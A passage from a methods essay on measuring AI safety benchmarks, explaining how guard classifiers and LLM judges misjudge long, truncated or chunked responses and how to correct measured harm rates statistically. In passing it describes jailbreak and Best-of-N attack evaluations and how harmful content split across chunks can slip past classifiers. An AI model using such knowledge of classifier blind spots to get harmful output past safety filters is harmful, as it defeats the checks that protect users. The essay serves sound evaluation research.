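The rule could account for all of Mixtral's drop and most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Across the 16 models, it would lower the average safe rate from 70% to 51%, which is more than half of the reported fall. This estimate probably overstates the rule's effect, since two responses to the same instruction and documents tend to be safe or unsafe together. The rule can't be the main cause of Llama 3.1 8B's drop. Even if the model's two responses were never unsafe in the same case, the rule alone couldn't have lowered its safe rate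 below 48%, and it scored 13%.

Lu and colleagues also varied the amount of text for 200 of the instructions. The safe rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply between no documents and 500 words, then hardly changed. The team suggests that relevant content affects these models more than length does. But the summariser and the context rules enter the evaluation at the same point, so a change in the evaluator could have contributed to the drop. The evidence about Llama 3.1 is better, because its safe rate kept falling as the documents grew and the evaluator stayed the same. The summariser may also make this evidence more reliable, since the third copy reads a summary instead of the documents and its input grows much less than the target model's.

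### Cutting responses before labelling

Some researchers limit how much of a response the classifier reads. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama Guard 3 at most the first 1,024 tokens of each answer and the HarmBench classifier at most 512. The study tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, to see whether running fewer experts to make a model faster also makes it less likely to refuse.

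Cutting every response at the same point limits how much harmless text can dilute a harmful passage. It also removes any harmful text after the cut, so the evaluator judges only the opening of the response. The opening is a reasonable substitute for the whole response when a model either refuses or complies in its first sentence. It would fail in an experiment that varies the position of the harmful request, because the target model might answer four harmless requests before the harmful one.

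*SafeStart* stopped generation at 512 tokens, so for most of its models Llama Guard 3 rarely had to truncate the responses further. The share of responses that reached the 512-token limit rose from 5.6% to 9.7% for Qwen1.5-MoE when it used three of its four experts instead of all four. For Ling-lite, the share was between 32% and 38%. Llama Guard 3 therefore judged more incomplete responses for some models and conditions than for others, although the four-point rise for Qwen1.5-MoE seems too small to explain that model's main result.

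In that result, Llama Guard 3 measured a rise of 18.4 points in harmful responses when the team used a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Two annotators who did not know which condition each response came from measured a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful responses, and 17.0 when they also counted partial compliance. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama Guard 3 measured a rise of 6.6 points, while the annotators measured 4.7 with partial compliance and 2.5 without it. The 2.5-point rise was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence for an effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on whether partial compliance counts as harmful. The larger effect holds under either definition.

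### Testing whether length predicts the score

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse with an explanation suited to the request instead of a fixed sentence, and found that the resulting safety lasted longer through further training. They had a particular reason to worry about length, because an evaluator that gave higher safety scores to long, cautious answers could have produced the same result.

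Zhang and colleagues took 998 responses that a grader had classified as refusals and compared their length with a harm score from 1 to 5. The explanatory refusals averaged 71 words and the fixed ones 17, but both had an average score of 1.09. Longer refusals scored slightly worse overall, with a correlation of 0.208 between length and harm score. The team also gave the judge short refusals and versions padded with empty text, and both received the safest score.

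This is fairly good evidence that the judge didn't reward wordy refusals, but weak evidence about length in general, because 96.3% of the refusals already had the lowest possible score and none was longer than 95 words. The test also doesn't cover the error that matters most in experiments on length, which is giving a harmful response a lower score because harmless text surrounds it.

The same experiment limited each response to 100 tokens. An English word is usually a little more than one token, so an average explanatory refusal of 71 words came close to the limit, while a fixed refusal of 17 words did not. Some explanatory responses probably stopped mid-sentence. If any would have gone on to give harmful details, no evaluator could have detected those details.

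Zhang and colleagues also scored the responses of four models with three evaluators. The original model had no safety training.

| | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | StrongREJECT score (0–1) | Usable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
| Trained on an existing model's refusals | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% |
| Trained on explanatory refusals | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

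The model trained on explanatory refusals did best on all three measures, but the measured effect of training on fixed refusals depends on the evaluator. Llama Guard 3 flagged less than half as many responses after that training, while the StrongREJECT score, which depends on how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, rose slightly. This is probably because many of the original model's answers were objectionable but useless. The grader for usable detail put 224 of that model's 520 responses in the same class as refusals, which also includes answers that don't provide what the user asked for. With a stricter threshold for usable detail, the explanatory model no longer did best. Its rate was 5.2%, compared with 4.0% for training on fixed refusals and 3.3% for training on an existing model's refusals.

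### Which benchmark comparisons are exposed

Comparisons between short and long inputs are the most vulnerable to evaluator effects, since length can change the classifier's recall, the evaluator's design and the scoring rule at once. Comparisons across formats are also at risk, because classifiers miss different amounts of harm in stories, code and plain lists. A leaderboard that ranks target models on identical requests can also be affected, because the models' responses still differ. Ling-lite reached the 512-token limit several times as often as Qwen1.5-MoE in *SafeStart*, and Llama 3's refusals set off the Moderation API far more often than Llama 2's.

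False positives inflate an attack's measured success rate more when the attack makes many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack called Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if a judge flags any of the responses. If the judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses, compared with 1% for a single response. The team found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from false positives, so its advantage over attacks with fewer attempts is partly due to the judge's errors.

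The choice of evaluator affects benchmark results more when the harm is subtle than when it is obvious. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six language-model judges on English responses to violent and criminal requests, the judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, the verdicts matched 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. A ranking of models on financial advice could therefore change with a different judge.

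Large differences measured under fixed conditions are much more reliable. Under all eight evaluators in Wan and colleagues' experiment, removing the refusal pattern was far more effective than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. In *LongSafety*, Claude 3.5 Haiku was safe in 78% of the long cases and Mistral 7B in 12%, under the same evaluator and the same two-response rule. An evaluator with about 95% recall and 11% false alarms would need very different error rates on the two models to create a gap that large.

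A difference in a classifier's recall distorts benchmark results more when harmful responses are more common. The HarmBench classifier's recall differed by 39 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but this created a false difference of only about two points in their measured harm rates because 5% of the responses were harmful. If half had been harmful, the false difference would have been about 19 points, larger than many of the improvements that safety papers report.

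## How to check and correct classifier labels

A researcher can find out how much a classifier distorts a comparison by labeling some of the responses by hand. The sample should be random within every condition and include responses that the classifier passed.

### Labelling a sample from every condition

Annotators shouldn't see the classifier's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. It acknowledges that its labelling form showed an automatic judge's verdict, which drew people's labels towards that verdict. This bias makes a judge look more accurate than it is. The researcher should also shuffle responses from all the conditions together. Annotators will notice that some responses are long, but they needn't know what the experiment compares or what result the researcher expects.

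The researcher can then report unsafe recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F) for each condition, with the counts behind them. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repairing a comparison afterwards is often infeasible unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs. At a minimum, the logs should hold each response, the exact text the classifier received and the score it returned.

Small samples leave both rates uncertain. If a classifier catches 40 of 50 harmful responses, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Changes in recall are even less certain. If the classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful short responses and 40 of 50 harmful long ones, the measured fall is 10 points, but the interval runs from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 24. When 40% of responses are harmful, a 24-point fall creates a false difference of nearly 10 points in the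 measured harm rate, so 50 harmful responses per condition are too few to rule out a serious distortion.

To find 50 harmful responses, a researcher must label about 125 randomly chosen responses when 40% are harmful, but about 1,000 when 5% are. When harm is rare, the researcher can label a larger fraction of the responses the classifier flagged than of those it passed, then weight each label by the number of responses it represents. The passed group still needs a large sample. If annotators find no harm in 100 responses drawn from 10,000 that passed, as many as 3% of that group, or 300 responses, could still be harmful.

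TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling a sample by hand before building or choosing a classifier, because that sample may be enough to answer the question. In the earlier example where the classifier hid a rise in harm from 30% to 55%, manual labels for 125 responses in each condition would show a rise of about 25 points, give or take 12.

### Correcting a measured rate

Once a researcher has estimated R and F, a formula turns the measured rate q into an estimate of the true rate p. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave it for medical tests that estimate how common a disease is:

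p = (q − F) ÷ (R − F)

In the invented example where the true rate was the same for short and long inputs, the classifier flagged 21.2% of the responses to long inputs, with a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The formula gives (0.212 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.192 ÷ 0.48 = 0.40, which is the true rate. For short inputs it gives (0.39 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), which is also 0.40, so the corrected rates no longer differ.

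If a researcher measured R and F only on short inputs and used those rates for long inputs too, the corrected figure for long inputs would be (0.212 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 19%. The false gap between short and long inputs would grow from 18 points to 21, and readers might trust it more because a correction was applied.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen because it graded Gemma's answers much less accurately. Correcting the scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula and one pair of error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but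 the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the judge's quality didn't differ detectably between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points. Failing to detect a difference in error rates is therefore a poor reason to assume there isn't one, especially with a small sample.

The interval for biology was wide because R − F was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, and the formula divides every error by that number. A one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error in the corrected rate of 1.2 points when R − F is 0.85 and 2.1 points when it is 0.48. For Llama Guard 4 on the 32,768-word texts in *LongGuard*, R − F was about 0.06, so a one-point error would become 17 points. If R equals F, a flag gives no information about harm, and the formula can't be used because it would divide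 by zero.

Poor estimates of R and F can also produce impossible answers. In the study of recommended titles, one dataset had only three manually labelled titles that weren't in the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known types of fault in conversations with AI agents. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, which left the formula with nothing to correct. A measured rate of zero from such a judge is compatible with almost any true rate.

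*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies a simpler correction, multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back harm the judge missed. In the invented example, it would give 36% for short inputs and 20% for long ones, so most of the false gap would remain.

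### Combining manual and automatic labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses manual labels only to estimate R and F. It ignores what a random manual sample shows directly, which is how many of the responses are harmful. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as the flagged share of the full dataset plus the average gap between manual and automatic labels in the sample:

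p = q + (harmful share of the sample − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose annotators judge 39% of a random sample of long responses harmful and the classifier flags 20% of the same sample. Adding the 19-point gap to the 21.2% flagged in the full dataset gives a corrected estimate of 40.2%. A refinement of this method, called PPI++, gives the automatic labels less weight when they predict the manual ones poorly, so if the classifier is useless, the estimate uses only the manual labels.

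The next table applies these formulas to the invented example. In each condition the classifier labels 1,000 responses, and both the classifier and the annotators label another 125, of which 50 are harmful. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error for the true harmful rate.

| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Manual labels alone | ±8.6 points | ±8.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.3 points | ±13.3 points |
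| PPI | ±5.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points | ±7.2 points |

For long inputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the manual labels alone, so the researcher would do better to ignore the classifier's labels than to correct them this way. PPI++ uses the classifier's labels to improve precision by about as much as 50 extra manual labels would for long inputs and 230 for short ones.

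Lee and colleagues found the same limit in practice when they tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. With every judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was less precise than an estimate from an equal number of manual labels alone. Their analysis implies that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of item must be right at least about 85% of the time for this correction to help, even with unlimited automatic labels. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

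They still prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for reusing an old set of manual labels. The formula allows the harmful rate in that set to differ from the rate in the experiment, provided that R and F are the same, whereas PPI needs a random sample from the condition under study. But they acknowledge that response length may change R and F, so they suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results.

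No correction method can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate manual samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24. The true lead was 4.8 points, just outside that interval. Fiedler advises researchers in this position to weaken their claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

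A study that varies length, topic and target model together needs a correction that works inside a regression. TeBlunthuis and colleagues fit two linked models for this purpose. One predicts whether a response is truly harmful from its attributes, x. The other, the error model, predicts the classifier's verdict from the true label and the same attributes. For a response without a manual label, the method allows for both possibilities:

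P(flag | x) = P(harmful | x) × R(x) + P(harmless | x) × F(x)

For a response with a manual label, only the matching term applies. The software then finds the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable, which is why the method is called maximum-likelihood adjustment. For a single rate with no attributes, the method gives the same margins as PPI++ in the table.

The simulated datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 items and 100 to 400 manual labels. In the simulation closest to a safety experiment, a classifier with 73% accuracy measured the outcome, and its errors were correlated with one of the explanatory variables. Of the three corrections tested in that simulation, only maximum-likelihood adjustment converged on the true effect. Its estimates were much more precise than those from manual labels alone, but only in the larger datasets.

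The method depends on a correct error model. Leaving length out means assuming that R and F are the same at every length, which the researcher set out to avoid. A likelihood-ratio test can show whether adding length improves the error model's fit. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also recommend publishing the uncorrected estimate beside the corrected one.

### Splitting long texts into chunks

A researcher can also change what the classifier reads instead of correcting its labels afterwards. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues split each text into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each chunk, and flagged the whole text if any chunk was flagged. A harmful passage makes up a larger share of its chunk than of the whole text, unless a chunk boundary splits the passage.

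The team used part of its data to choose the best chunk size for each text length, separately for prompts and responses. It kept any "unsafe" label the classifier had given the whole text. The table shows F1 on the remaining *LongGuard* texts, then the average change over five test sets. Two of those sets contain only harmful texts and use recall instead of F1. The table also includes attention sharpening, the team's other remedy.

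| | F1, original | F1, chunking | F1, sharpening | Average change, chunking | Average change, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
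| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |

Chunking helped the weakest classifiers most. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard already had high scores and gained almost nothing on average. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's average gain came from the many-shot jailbreaks that had made its output unreadable. Its recall on those rose from 11% to 100%. Tuning the chunk size mattered little. A single fixed setting raised the six classifiers' average score from 61.8 to 82.2, compared with 83.6 for the full procedure.

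Chunking also causes more false alarms. According to the appendix to *LongGuard*, it lowered average safe recall from 83.1% to 70.6%. Unsafe recall, inferred from the published scores, rose from roughly 54% to 84%, so F1 still improved. On two test sets built from longer model responses, safe recall changed less, falling by 5 points on one and rising by 1 point on the other.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of chunks. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless text with K chunks is

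1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula for attacks that make repeated attempts. If a classifier has a 2% false-positive rate per chunk, a harmless text of 100 chunks has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once. Keeping the rate for the whole text at 2% would require a rate of about 0.02% per chunk, which would mean raising the cut-off and missing more harm.

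Errors on neighbouring chunks are unlikely to be independent, so the real false-positive rate may be lower than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. Chen and colleagues measured the rate for fixed chunk sizes. With 128-word chunks, the average rose from 18% on 256-word texts to 58% on 32,768-word texts. It reached 75% with 64-word chunks and 35% with 512-word chunks. The rates would probably be higher on natural documents than on the pre-screened filler used in these tests.

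Chunking therefore doesn't make a classifier neutral about length. If a target model never produced harm, its measured harmful rate with 128-word chunks would still rise from 18% to 58% as responses grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Researchers who use chunking still need manual labels at each length. Chunking can make the statistical correction more precise, though, because it raised R − F from about 0.37 to 0.54, averaged over the lengths in *LongGuard*.

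Some harm appears only when a reader puts several chunks together. One part of a response might name some household chemicals, another the quantities, and a third the order in which to mix them. A classifier could pass each chunk separately. A chunk can also look harmful only when read alone, as when it contains a hateful quotation that the next chunk condemns. *LongGuard* can't show how often either occurs, because its harmful passages are mostly short and self-contained. The hate texts that Chu and colleagues' filters detected far more often in chunks were also mostly short and self-contained. Overlapping chunks would help with a passage that a boundary cuts in two, but not with pieces thousands of words apart.

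The procedure also takes more computation than a single pass. It processed 1.4 times as many tokens for inputs of 256 words and 2.9 times as many for inputs of 32,768 words. However, it works without access to the model's internals, so researchers can use it with OpenAI's Moderation API.

### Sharpening attention

Attention sharpening acts on the small group of heads that attend most strongly to harmful passages. It divides each head's scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax turns them into weights, which widens the gaps between the scores. At a temperature of 0.5, a harmful token that used to get 20 times as much attention as a filler token gets 20², or 400 times as much. In the earlier toy calculation, a 50-token passage among 32,000 filler tokens would go from 3% of the head's attention to 38%. The method can be used without knowing where the harmful passage is, unlike the experiment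 in which the team amplified attention to it directly.

On 32,768-word texts, the best sharpening setting raised the six classifiers' average F1 from 40 to 56, while the best chunk size raised it to 78. Safe recall fell less with sharpening than with chunking, from 83.1% to 78.1%, and sharpening processed at most 1.8 times as many tokens as a single pass. Sharpening requires the model's weights, so it can't be used with closed services. Its main weakness for measurement is that F1 still fell steeply with length, so error rates would still differ between short and long conditions.

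### The limits of manual labels

All these corrections treat manual labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have a rule for settling disputes, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that annotators make no errors. Both assumptions are harder to meet when texts are long. At 240 words a minute, a 256-word response takes about a minute to read, while a 32,768-word response takes more than two hours. If two annotators each read 125 responses, they would need about 4 hours in total for the short ones and about 570 hours for the long ones.

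Tired annotators may skim a long response and miss a harmful paragraph. If they catch all the harmful responses among the short ones but only 90% among the long ones, a true rate of 40% in both conditions will be measured as 40% for short responses and 36% for long ones. The error in the manual labels then differs between conditions, and a correction based on those labels reproduces it. Researchers can test for this by inserting passages known to be harmful into long, harmless responses and counting how many the annotators find. They can also report agreement between annotators separately for each condition, although two tired people can miss the same paragraph and still agree.

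Two careful people may disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether a parody is harmful or whether vague advice counts as help with a crime. They can agree on a single label through discussion, but this can hide how much the result depends on the label they chose. Researchers can test whether a conclusion holds by analysing the data under both a strict and a lenient criterion. In *SafeStart*, it held under both for only one of the two models. Lee and colleagues suggest that where people systematically disagree, researchers may need to estimate the spread of human judgements instead of one true rate.

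Some labels also need an expert to check them. Most readers can tell whether a model refused, but judging whether a recipe for a toxin would work takes a chemist, and judging a translation takes someone who reads both languages. Limited expert time may reduce the sample to a few dozen responses, which makes the intervals wide again. Statistical models can allow for errors by both annotators and classifiers, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that such models are considerably more complex and require further assumptions.

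### Matching the check to the question

Researchers who know which part of the input is harmful can avoid much of the problem. In the translation example, they can give the classifier only the German version of the weapon paragraph from each response. The classifier then receives nearly the same text in both conditions, so dilution can't change its label. This method would miss harm that the target model added elsewhere, and someone has to check that the extracted paragraph is the right one.

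Before running an experiment, researchers can also take responses that people have already labelled, surround them with harmless text like that expected in the long condition, and count how often the classifier's label changes. This shows whether the classifier is worth using. Researchers still need to label a sample from the experiment itself by hand, because real long responses differ from padded short ones.

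| Research question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Can the target model produce this kind of harm at all? | A person confirms at least one flagged response |
| How common is harm in one condition? | A random manual sample, combined with the classifier's labels through PPI++ |
| Does length, mix or order change the harmful rate? | A separate manual sample and a separate correction for each condition |
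| How do length, topic and target model act together? | Maximum-likelihood adjustment, with all three in the error model |
| Does a known harmful passage survive translation? | Extraction of the translated passage, with manual checks |
| Does an attack succeed within many attempts? | A person reads the flagged attempts for each request and a sample of the rest |
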